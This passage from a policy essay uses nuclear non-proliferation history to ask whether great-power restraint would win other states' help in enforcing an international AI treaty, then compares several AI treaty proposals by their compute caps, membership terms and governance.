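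They got neither. The final document only encouraged states to adopt the protocol. It strongly condemned North Korea's tests but did not name Iran as a violator. The 2010 conference was far more successful than the 2005 one, but its nonproliferation passages were weaker than its disarmament passages, which had changed most since earlier conferences. The bargain requires nearly the reverse. Christopher Ford, the critic of the "credibility thesis", warned in the Hudson Institute's *The 2010 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (2010) that reaching an agreement is no particular success in itself.

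A defender could reply that the nuclear powers had not yet delivered much. New START took effect only in February 2011, so it had not yet removed any warheads from service when the delegates met. Domestic opposition had stalled ratification of the test ban, and the United States had announced a ten-year, $180 billion plan to modernise its arsenal and the complex that supports it. It was also unclear whether the other nuclear powers shared Obama's aim. France and Russia joined the United States in resisting a timetable for disarmament, and China blocked a call for all five recognised nuclear powers to stop producing bomb material.

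Timing also mattered, because most of the American initiatives came in the last few months before the conference. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mainly developing countries that included 116 of the treaty's members, had spent much of the previous year waiting for concrete action, so its members had little time to agree on what to offer in return.

Yet some governments rejected the exchange altogether. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Egypt's ambassador to the United Nations, Maged Abdelaziz, said before the conference that non-nuclear states would not accept new obligations every time disarmament advanced. More cuts might not have changed his mind.

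### What persuaded Egypt

Egypt's support was hard to do without because it chaired both the Non-Aligned Movement and the New Agenda Coalition and was a leading member of the Arab League. It most wanted progress on the 1995 Middle East resolution. In private talks, the United States agreed to a 2012 regional conference on a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and accepted a mild call for Israel to join the treaty. Egypt and its Arab allies then supported the final document, and Iran joined the consensus at the last moment.

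Potter and colleagues describe progress on the Middle East as a necessary condition for any agreed document. They suggest that this deal led several non-aligned states to accept much less on disarmament than they had sought, although outsiders cannot be sure because so much of the negotiation took place in private. If they are right, linkage did work in 2010, but through a regional concession. Obama's wider policy may have made the deal possible by improving the mood, so the effects of the policy and the deal are difficult to separate.

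Later events strengthen the regional explanation. The promised 2012 conference on the Middle East never took place, and the 2015 Review Conference failed over how to convene it, even though New START was in force and the United States and Russia were reducing their deployed warheads to meet its limits.

### The vote on Iran

Sanctions measure enforcement more directly than conference documents do. On 9 June 2010, less than two weeks after the Review Conference ended, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1929. It expanded an arms embargo on Iran and tightened other restrictions because Iran had not complied with earlier demands over its nuclear programme. Twelve members voted in favour, Brazil and Turkey voted against and Lebanon abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010).

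Peter Crail notes that nobody on the Council had voted against sanctions on Iran before. While George W. Bush was president, the Council had passed two rounds unanimously, in 2006 and 2007, and a third in 2008 with only Indonesia abstaining. By a simple count of votes, support for sanctions was lower after the Prague speech than before it.

That count is unfair to Obama in some ways. The 2010 sanctions were tougher, so they required more of the states that voted for them, and the Council's ten elected members change from year to year. Brazil and Turkey were also defending their own diplomacy when they voted no. In May they had persuaded Iran to deposit 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in Turkey in return for 120 kilograms of fuel for a research reactor. A similar offer from the major powers had failed the previous autumn, and Iran had enriched much more uranium since. One day after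 the announcement, Clinton said that the permanent members had agreed on a draft of new sanctions. The two no votes therefore need not have had anything to do with American warheads or Article VI.

American restraint is more likely to have mattered through its influence on Russia and China, since either could have vetoed the resolution. Obama had improved relations with Moscow, dropped plans for missile-defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic, and negotiated New START. The posture review had predicted that better strategic relations would make both countries more helpful against proliferation. But Russia and China had also voted for the three earlier rounds of sanctions, so their votes in 2010 are not by themselves evidence of a change. At most, American concessions to Russia may have secured stricter terms or a faster agreement. That would be a bargain between two nuclear powers,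 whereas the AI proposal depends on restraint persuading states like Brazil.

### What the country studies found

Sagan and Vaynman asked specialists to examine how other governments responded to Obama's nuclear policy. Their collection contains nine studies of individual countries, one of NATO and one of the Review Conference. The contributors looked for four ways American policy might influence others. It might make a government feel safer or less safe, change ideas about how a responsible nuclear power behaves, strengthen one side in a domestic debate, or create room for bargaining.

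*Scott D. Sagan*, Stanford FSI's summary of the collection, reports influence in several countries. Russia adopted a more moderate nuclear doctrine than it otherwise would have. Britain brought its policy close to American policy, and some NATO members pressed to remove short-range nuclear weapons from Europe. Indonesia began to ratify the test ban, and its foreign minister told the Review Conference that Indonesia would not wait for the United States or anyone else.

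If the studies are right about causes, restraint led to these changes, but nearly all of them concern the states' own weapons, their doctrines or their support for disarmament. None involves a state agreeing to stop shipments, punish a violator or submit to closer inspection. They support the idea that restraint can encourage more restraint, which is a different claim from the linkage hypothesis. The 2010 conference is the closest example to enforcement in the summary. Harald Müller, a German scholar who attended, credits Obama's policy with halting the treaty's decline and making Egypt and Brazil more willing to compromise. But he also finds that the non-aligned states rejected any strengthening of the tools against proliferation.

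Elsewhere the influence was slight. Chinese leaders suspected that the United States would use American and Russian cuts to press China, whose arsenal was growing. The studies of India and Pakistan found little effect, in Pakistan's case because its fear of India mattered more. Brazil, Egypt and South Africa opposed new limits on civilian nuclear technology. Stanford FSI lists several possible motives for such countries, including resentment of unequal rules left over from colonial times and a wish to keep the option of building a bomb. Some were also bargaining, and waited to see what the nuclear powers would do before offering anything. Only the governments that were bargaining, and perhaps the resentful ones, are likely to respond to reductions.

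There is also evidence that a leading power can influence others to loosen their limits. India had closely copied an American promise about when not to use nuclear weapons. After the Bush administration's 2001 posture review gave nuclear weapons a role against chemical and biological threats, India revised its own policy in 2003 to allow nuclear retaliation for such attacks. Sagan and Vaynman treat this as a case of one government learning from another what is acceptable. If so, other states may be quicker to copy a leading power that loosens its limits than to help enforce limits when it tightens them.

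The collection appeared in March 2011, less than a year after the posture review. Its editors expected reactions to develop slowly and told contributors to look for early signs. By then, contributors could observe mostly speeches and internal debate. A government might have become stricter about exports or inspections several years later, but that change would have been much harder to trace to Prague.

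### 2026: the treaty that lapsed

If nuclear restraint encourages other states to enforce, its end should make them less willing to do so. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving the United States and Russia with no binding limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in more than fifty years. Russia offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year, but the United States had not reciprocated when the British think tank BASIC published its analysis *A Broken Bargain?* after that spring's Review Conference.

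The conference ended on 22 May with no agreed outcome, the third such failure in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, went through four drafts. The text was modest. Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that it would have reaffirmed support for the treaty and the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a paragraph that said Iran had breached its obligations and could never acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on references to Iran's programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty* (2026). When Viet proposed that states at least agree on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well.

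The sequence of events only weakly supports blaming New START's expiry for the 2026 conference's failure, since the conferences of 2015 and 2022 also failed while the treaty was in force. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an eyewitness account of the final day in 2026, Elbahtimy recalls that disputes over the Middle East and Ukraine dominated the end of those two earlier meetings, but says they hid wide disappointment with weak drafts. Discontent over disarmament may therefore have made delegates less willing to rescue a text, even when another dispute blocked it.

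Evidence of a link to enforcement is even harder to find. The UN's disarmament chief told the 2026 conference that nuclear powers were wrong to assume other states would keep their nonproliferation obligations if the nuclear powers neglected their own. BASIC argues that the lapse of New START has weakened the Non-Proliferation Treaty's legitimacy, but it gives no example of a government that has reduced its help with enforcement in response. No state appears to have announced that it would relax export controls, refuse inspectors or ignore sanctions because New START had expired. Governments may do such things quietly, though, and eight months is a short time to detect them.

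Israel and the United States also attacked Iran, a state without nuclear weapons, in the same period, which makes any later change difficult to interpret. A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that the attacks reinforced a belief that giving up nuclear weapons brings no real security. If a government becomes less cooperative in 2027, it might be reacting to the missing treaty, the attacks, or the growth of the Chinese arsenal, which has roughly doubled in five years.

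### How much four episodes can settle

These episodes were not controlled experiments, and the nuclear powers offered something different each time. In 1968 they promised to negotiate, while in 2010 the United States and Russia had signed a treaty that they had not yet carried out. They never offered deep, verified cuts in exchange for specific acts of enforcement. A critic can fairly say that restraint has failed to bring about enforcement whenever it was tried. A supporter can fairly reply that nobody has tried it properly, though that reply becomes less convincing with each attempt.

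The refusal to make the Additional Protocol compulsory in 2010 is still fairly good evidence against the view that restraint has a strong effect on enforcement, but it is almost no help in choosing between a modest effect and none. Suppose a reader starts with equal confidence in a strong effect, a modest effect and no effect. Suppose also that the chance of getting a compulsory Protocol was 60% if the effect was strong, 20% if it was modest and 10% if there was none. These percentages are guesses, but with them the refusal lowers the reader's confidence in a strong effect from 33% to 19%, while confidence in a modest effect rises to 38% and in no effect to 43%. This is compatible with Jeffrey Knopf's judgement that the effect exists but is modest.

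Linkage might also work better for AI than the nuclear evidence suggests. Review Conferences work by consensus among some 190 states, so Iran alone could block a text that almost everyone else would have accepted. An AI agreement would depend much more on a small number of chipmakers and data-centre hosts. If Japan, the Netherlands and Malaysia responded to American restraint, Egypt's failure to do so would matter less.

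But such states would probably bring other demands to the talks, as Egypt did over the Middle East. Egypt cared about warheads in general and supported the 2010 document when it got something on Israel. Malaysia might care about the length of the leaders' training runs and still base its decision on access to chips, the future of its data centres or what Singapore had agreed to. Washington and Beijing would then have to find out what each country wanted and offer it, in addition to accepting limits on themselves.

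## How nuclear rules were enforced without reductions

Scheinman recalls predictions from the 1960s that 20 to 25 states could soon have nuclear weapons. Nine have them today, although *Durable institution under fire* counts more than thirty that have explored the option. Much of this success in limiting their spread came while the Soviet Union was expanding its arsenal, from about 17,000 warheads in 1974 to about 40,000 in 1986. During those years, the Soviet Union also helped the United States restrict nuclear exports and head off a suspected South African test.

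A rival explanation of the record therefore does not depend on disarmament. It holds that the strongest states had their own reasons to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and did so by protecting some and threatening others. Dalton (2026) judges that the American effort, often made with the Soviet Union, was remarkably effective, with exceptions such as Israel, India and Pakistan. If this explanation is complete, the United States and China could try to keep advanced AI from other countries without accepting any limits themselves.

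### Coe and Vaynman's model of collusion

Scholars have usually described the Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a grand bargain, in which non-nuclear states gave up the bomb in exchange for civilian nuclear help and a promise of disarmament, or as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed the rules. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that neither the bargain nor the cartel would have worked without the other.

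In this account, most states would rather go without the bomb than live in a world where every state has it, and they will abstain as long as they expect their rivals to abstain too. A few states want the bomb regardless. If one of them gets it, its neighbours lose their reason to hold back, so someone has to stop those few states for the others to keep abstaining.

Stopping a state from building a bomb takes a lot of effort, so the number of resisters matters. Suppose, for illustration, that ten states could build a bomb, that stopping each one takes 5 units of effort, and that each of the two superpowers gains the equivalent of 20 units if none of the ten builds one. Forcing all ten to abstain would take 50 units, or 25 from each superpower, which is more than either gains. If eight abstain willingly, forcing the other two takes only 10 units, or 5 from each superpower, and enforcement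 is clearly worthwhile.

The superpowers also have to trust each other. If the United States kept its allies from building nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union helped its allies get them, the United States would bear the burden of enforcement and end up weaker. So each enforces only if the other does, and neither protects a state that the other is pressuring. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion rather than cooperation because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of some other states.

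According to the theory, the superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons. France and China then built bombs and became much harder for their patrons to manage, which made the superpowers more willing to take on the burden of enforcement.

Coe and Vaynman support the model with archival evidence that the two superpowers pressed other states to accept the treaty, responded together to suspicious nuclear activity and refused to help countries that wanted a bomb. They also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when a state failed to join or comply, and report that the data fit the model's predictions. This is good evidence that the superpowers worked together, but weaker evidence that their cooperation kept the number of nuclear states down, because some states without a bomb may never have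 wanted one.

In a review published with three others in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded but disputes why. He gives most weight to strategic parity. Once the Soviet Union could strike the United States, sharing nuclear weapons with European allies became too dangerous for Washington, and both sides needed to stabilise Europe. Moscow's main fear throughout was a German bomb. Nuti cites research by Balazs Szalontai in which a Soviet diplomat said that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it, partly because a nuclear India might help balance China.

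For AI, a lot depends on whether Nuti is right. China is far behind the United States in AI compute and may see little benefit in enforcing rules that protect the leader's position. Its nuclear history is not encouraging either, since it stayed outside the treaty until 1992 and American officials concluded in 1983 that it had helped Pakistan's weapons programme.

### Threats that worked before anyone carried them out

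From 1976, American law required the government to cut off economic and military aid to certain countries that imported equipment for making bomb material. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that such sanctions have a poor reputation because people judge them by the wrong cases, namely the countries that were sanctioned, most of which continued their nuclear programs.

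Suppose ten governments consider starting a weapons programme. Seven rely heavily on the United States and drop the idea because they expect American sanctions. The other three have little to lose, so they go ahead, and sanctions fail to stop them. Because of this selection effect, a researcher who studied only the sanctions imposed would find three failures and no successes, and would miss the seven programmes that the threat of sanctions stopped.

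If Miller is right, states that depend on the United States should have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the threat of sanctions became credible. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller 2014), finds this pattern since the late 1970s and attributes most of the worldwide decline in new programmes to deterrence by sanctions. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, by the rough count in Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

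With so few programmes, other causes are hard to rule out. Supplier controls and wider membership of the treaty came at about the same time as the sanctions laws. Many of the countries that depended on American aid were also under American protection, so confidence in that protection, rather than fear of losing aid, may explain some of their restraint. By 1980 several of the countries that most wanted a bomb had already started programmes, which left fewer to begin later.

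South Korea and Taiwan strengthen Miller's argument, because both faced serious security threats and had already started work, yet stopped under American pressure. From his studies of Taiwan and Pakistan, Miller concludes that a credible threat of sanctions can halt a running programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. But Washington did not always keep its threats credible. It cut aid to Pakistan in 1979, but needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Defence secretary Harold Brown said that Washington still objected to the Pakistani programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

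The treaty allowed this because it prescribes no punishments. Kaplow (2015) notes that the punishing state nearly always decides for itself whether to enforce, and argues that governments look for signs of whether punishment will change the violator's behaviour, such as its membership in related agreements. This discretion would be a problem for an AI agreement, with or without reductions. Malaysia depends on American chips and so is open to the same kind of threat, but it might reasonably expect Washington to overlook violations if it became an important military partner.

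### Protection, and its price

A country that feels safe has less reason to build a bomb. During the Cold War the United States placed nuclear weapons on allied territory, certified allied pilots to deliver them and set up forums to consult allies about their use, according to Chatham House's *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* (2025).

The statistical evidence mostly supports the idea that such guarantees work. In their introduction to a collection of quantitative studies, Gartzke and Kroenig report that Bleek and Lorber found support for it in 2014. Britain and France, however, built bombs despite having American protection. A simple comparison of countries with and without guarantees could make guarantees look less effective than they are, because the United States often protected countries in danger, which had the strongest reasons to want a bomb. It could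 also make them look more effective, because some allies had to promise restraint to get protection. In 1954, for instance, West Germany renounced making nuclear weapons on its soil as part of the agreements that brought it into NATO.

Scholars also disagree about whether protection is enough without a threat to withdraw it. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy's study of West Germany between 1954 and 1969, concludes that a patron may also need to threaten its ally with abandonment. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, thinks such coercion did less than scholars have assumed. He finds that it is easier to keep an ally from starting a programme than to make it stop, and that troops stationed in the region do much to make a guarantee believable. South Korea fits this well, since it began its programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn one of its two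 divisions there.

None of this required the United States to reduce its arsenal, and allies might have felt less safe if it had. But protection was expensive, and it has no obvious equivalent in AI. Washington could, for example, promise to help defend Malaysia's computer networks against attacks by AI systems, but Malaysia would have to believe that help would come in time.

Rewards can also backfire. Gartzke and Kroenig describe a study by Brown and Kaplow which found that the IAEA's programme of help with civilian nuclear work, called technical cooperation, made proliferation more likely. Draft AI agreements that reward members with access to computing power could have the same side effect if that computing power, or the expertise gained in running it, helps a member break the rules.

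### Exporters agree on terms

India's test on 18 May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it. The suppliers had provided the reactor and heavy water on terms that were too loose.

One supplier could not easily tighten its terms alone, because customers could buy from another. In the mid-1970s French companies were arranging to sell Pakistan and South Korea plants for separating plutonium, and West German companies were selling Brazil a complete set of nuclear technology, including uranium enrichment. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began confidential talks in London, which grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

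By early 1978 fifteen exporters had published common guidelines. The exporters would sell listed equipment and materials only if the buyer accepted international inspections of their use and promised not to make explosives with them. Members also agreed to show restraint in selling plants that could produce bomb material. France took part although it had not joined the treaty, and it backed out of its contract with Pakistan in 1978. South Korea had already given up its French plant under American pressure, but West Germany went ahead with its deal with Brazil.

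The controls had serious gaps. Pakistan bought parts for enrichment centrifuges from European firms, often choosing items that were not on the list. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret programme, the group finally added a list of equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses and required most buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. In 2008 the members exempted India from that requirement at American urging, although the group had been formed in response to India's nuclear test.

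A handful of nuclear exporters agreed on common rules without waiting for the superpowers to disarm, but they needed assurance that their competitors would accept the same terms. This is the closest nuclear precedent for asking chipmaking states to control their exports as part of an AI bargain.

### The test site in the Kalahari

The superpowers' most striking joint action came in August 1977, after Soviet satellites spotted what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, asked President Carter to help stop the test, and American intelligence confirmed the site. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany then pressed the South African government, which depended on some of them for nuclear technology and could not expect Moscow to protect it instead. On 23 August, Carter announced that South Africa had promised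 not to carry out a nuclear test.

South Africa abandoned the site but continued the programme. It built six bombs, then dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. The test that the great powers had stopped was also less advanced than they feared. In 1977 South Africa had not yet made enough enriched uranium for a weapon, and it had intended to test the device without its nuclear core.

The episode still compares well with Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev over China in 1963. This time Moscow made the approach, the target was a government it already opposed, and Brezhnev asked for diplomatic pressure, not a bombing raid.

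The superpowers showed some restraint in these years. In 1972 they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers and limited missile defences, and in 1977 they were negotiating a further agreement. However, both could still put more warheads on each missile, and the United States more than doubled its strategic warheads between 1970 and the mid-1980s, so South Africa had little reason to be impressed. If the arms talks helped, they probably did so by giving Washington and Moscow more practice in dealing with each other.

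### Enforcement after the Cold War

The collusion model was built for a world with two superpowers, but Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the division into two blocs had helped states resist pressure, because they could play one side off against the other. In their account, American dominance after 1991 greatly strengthened the effort against proliferation. Russia and China went along with it for a time, and the Security Council unanimously adopted every round of sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017.

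The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how this changed. China began calling for sanctions relief for North Korea in 2018. Russian cooperation weakened after the United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, also in 2018, and largely collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia came to rely on North Korean and Iranian arms for the war, while China more than doubled its imports of Iranian oil compared with the years before 2020. In May 2022, China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea.

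On 28 March 2024, Russia went further and vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that monitored the existing sanctions. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The panel had been investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia, so Russia was voting on whether its own conduct should remain under investigation. The sanctions stayed in force, but after 30 April no UN experts were monitoring them.

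In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can collect and publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it. China accounts for almost all of North Korea's recorded trade, so without China the team will find it much harder to stop violations than to report them.

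The dispute over Iran is more instructive because the negotiators of the 2015 agreement had anticipated a veto. When the Security Council suspended its earlier sanctions, including those of Resolution 1929, it also created a procedure called snapback. Any party to the agreement could complain that Iran was seriously violating it. Thirty days later the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with their own vetoes.

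Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue the suspension won only four votes on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, arguing that the European governments had not kept to the agreement and had no right to use the procedure. In October they joined Iran in declaring that the resolution containing the procedure had expired.

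The procedure got around the veto but did not produce common enforcement. Although the Council's rules could restore a legal duty, they could not make China stop buying oil. An AI treaty that automatically penalized violators would have the same weakness if a leading power refused to apply the penalties.

The United States shares responsibility for the breakdown. The Quincy Institute cites the argument that it damaged trust by leaving the Iran agreement, withdrawing from a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 and bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) called the near-term prospects for cooperation dim, even though it maintained that the United States, Russia and China still shared an interest in preventing nuclear proliferation.

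### Comparing the explanations

The 1970s and the 2020s best distinguish the two explanations. Enforcement became stronger in the 1970s even though the superpowers were adding strategic warheads. In the early 2020s, joint enforcement broke down while Russia and the United States still kept their deployed warheads near New START's limits. In both periods, relations between the great powers predict enforcement better than the size of their arsenals does. The two decades after the Cold War are less informative because they fit both explanations: arsenals shrank while Russia and China also cooperated with a dominant United States.

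Great-power collusion, backed by American threats and protection, therefore fits the nuclear record better than the linkage hypothesis, but it does not explain why most members of the treaty accepted inspections without being coerced. Coe and Vaynman's own model depends on such volunteers. The promise of disarmament may have persuaded some of them. Even Miller, whose work stresses American power, later listed the nuclear powers' failure to pursue disarmament among the things that could encourage new programmes (Miller 2024).

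Restraint could also support collusion directly. The United States and China would find it easier to act together against an outsider if each could see that the other was not using the arrangement to pull ahead. The limits would then matter mainly because they reassured each country about the other, and their effect on Malaysia would be an added benefit.

How much the volunteers matter depends on how many states would otherwise resist. In the earlier example with ten states, reducing the resisters from three to two lowers each superpower's enforcement burden by 2.5 units, but enforcement was already worthwhile. Reducing them from nine to seven lowers the burden from 22.5 to 17.5, which is below the gain of 20 and so makes enforcement worthwhile. Few countries ever seriously tried to build a bomb, so the nuclear powers may always have had few enough resisters to make enforcement worthwhile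 without volunteers. AI is useful to almost every business and government, and far more countries are likely to want it. If that leaves the leading states with too many resisters to justify enforcement, even a modest effect of restraint could decide whether they can enforce the rules at all.

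## AI treaty proposals: what each side gives and gets

The number of states that would resist a limit on AI depends partly on where the limit lies and what they get for accepting it. Researchers have written at least four detailed proposals, which differ on both points.

The oldest proposal is a short treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023. It would ban every AI system trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposed a non-proliferation treaty for AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in 2024 and posted in 2025. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if it had adequate safety rules. The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most complete, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each.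 The newest proposal is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

### What the leading powers would give up

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a fifth of what gpt-oss-120B took and 1/500 of what Grok 4 took. Developers could use up to 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, and smaller ones would not. Companies could keep running their existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the 10²⁴ FLOP limit by mid-2025.

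The draft sets the limit this low partly because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The paper also cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed cap would allow stronger models over time. To slow this, the draft restricts research on training methods and on better AI chips, and lets officials lower the cap at short notice. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead.

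A low cap also means more potential violators. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a thousand H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days. At 2025 prices those chips cost about $31 million, which many companies and most governments could afford. Belfield proposes extra scrutiny starting at 10²⁶ FLOP, which the same chips would take more than three years to reach. He expects international rules to concern only five to ten of the world's largest companies, and his threshold would rise as models grew.

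The leading powers would give up much less under Belfield's plan. Their companies would report large training runs and submit to safety tests, and regulators might eventually refuse a run they considered too risky, but there would be no fixed cap on the size of runs. He also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project. He thinks a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be possible by 2030, ten thousand times the computation he gives for OpenAI's GPT-4. His plan mainly governs who may work at the frontier and would let the frontier keep advancing.

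Miotti and Wasil wanted the leaders to give up the most. They also chose 10²⁴ FLOP, but their treaty forbids possessing or using a system above that limit as well as building one. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so OpenAI would have had to shut it down. Today, anyone with a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120B would also break the rule.

Plan A limits what AI can do instead of how much computation goes into it. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, from Japan, gives the fullest press account of its timetable. In 2029 the United States and China agree to pause development of new models while existing ones keep running. From 2030 they cap AI at about the level of top human experts and gradually put it to wider use. They keep the cap through 2039 while researchers learn to train reliably honest AI, and relax it from 2040. The scenario has superintelligence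 arriving in 2030 if there is no deal.

The ceiling still allows the leaders large gains. By 2035 in the scenario, AI does about 85% of work and the economy grows around 100% a year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. But a ceiling on ability is harder to define than one on the number of computing operations. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit ability directly, and limit computation only because they can measure it.

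### What other states would do, and what they would get

If Malaysia joined the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, it would accept the same training cap as the United States. Within 120 days it would have to register every group of chips larger than sixteen H100s and bring them into declared sites. Large commercial data centres could stay in place and in private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Malaysia would give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. It would also set up an agency to penalise banned research, and stop its citizens from helping with such research abroad.

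Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so the rules on permission would affect fairly modest projects. A Malaysian university that wanted to train a Malay-language model with ten times that much computation would have to submit its code and data for review and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. An American company would need the same two approvals, but no Malaysian official would have a say in its work.

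Malaysia's duties towards outsiders are lighter. It would have to refuse them chips and chip-making equipment, and assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against their banned projects. The draft encourages members to look for such projects abroad but does not require it. The commentary would let outsiders keep renting chips in member states, because inspectors would monitor how the chips were used, but members could also end these rentals. Malaysia might therefore lose less business than under a bargain that banned them.

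In return, Malaysia could keep buying AI chips, since sales between members would normally be allowed. The two leaders would also pay the agency's regular budget. In a follow-up essay, MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and helping poorer countries with technical advice and part of the cost. But even a member could buy chip-making equipment only if the United States and China both agreed, because a country might build a chip industry and then leave the coalition.

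Under Belfield's proposal, chip-making countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would sell only to buyers whose safety rules a new International AI Agency had found adequate. He expects these countries to take part because they fear unsafe systems built abroad, value their alliance with the United States, and don't want a "compute haven" to undercut their own firms. The nuclear exporters of the 1970s had similar reasons to agree on common terms.

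Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, offers other states the most. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. ITmedia reports that most states join a consortium by 2030, and that computing power and robot production spread to third countries. Miotti and Wasil's treaty offers only a promise to work in good faith on sharing the benefits of safe AI, and it has no provision for denying chips to states that stay out.

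### Who decides

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement run by an Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Together they would appoint the head of the technical agency, set policy and amend the treaty for every member state. Other states could suggest amendments and would attend a review conference every three years. The commentary compares the council to the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, which oversees nuclear inspections but has 35 members. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly and reflects where power over AI lies, and their proposal allows more members to be added.

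The vetoes also let the two leaders block enforcement against themselves. The council can demand extra monitoring, make a violator surrender hardware or call for sanctions, but only by consensus. If Malaysia asked for an inspection of a suspicious American site, for example, the council could order it only with American consent. Each leader's compliance would instead depend on the other's satellites, spies and threats.

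This is a problem for the linkage hypothesis, because other governments can be persuaded by restraint only if they believe it is real. The draft requires the technical agency to share everything it learns with Washington and Beijing, but gives no one else a right to that information. Malaysia could take some reassurance from China's silence, since China would have every reason to complain if it caught the United States cheating. But silence might also mean that the two had agreed to overlook each other's violations.

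Taiwan's disputed status complicates its membership. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement similar to Taiwan's existing nuclear inspections, which it accepts without being a party to the NPT. Taiwan would then have no seat on the council overseeing the agency that monitored its chip factories, while China would have a veto there.

Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would give every party a say in reviewing the threshold, at a meeting in Geneva at least once a year. Members would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. This arrangement is formally more equal, but it would leave enforcement to a body in which five countries have vetoes.

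### A coalition that some states refuse to join

MIRI argues in its essay that a partial coalition could keep outsiders from overtaking it if it controlled chips, chip factories and cloud computing. Members would get supervised computing power. Outsiders would get no new chips, and their existing ones would gradually fail or become obsolete. Members would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services so that firms outside the coalition could not profit from ignoring the rules. The proposal ties enforcement, which benefits everyone, to a reward that only members receive, as in Carraro and Marchiori's model.

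The essay warns that outsiders could hire away researchers, host secret projects for members, or find methods that need fewer chips. Monitoring them would also cost money, which would burden small countries most, so MIRI wants the founding powers to do much of the early monitoring. MIRI considers it vital that every country with a very large stock of advanced chips join. A "partial" agreement could therefore leave out countries with little computing power, but not China.

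How long a coalition could hold back outsiders by denying them chips depends as much on research as on the chips themselves. An outsider with a thousand H100s would need about 16 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a run started three years later could reach the same level of ability in about seven months. An isolated country would probably make slower progress than the whole field has, and MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. But such a state could start from the research already published elsewhere.

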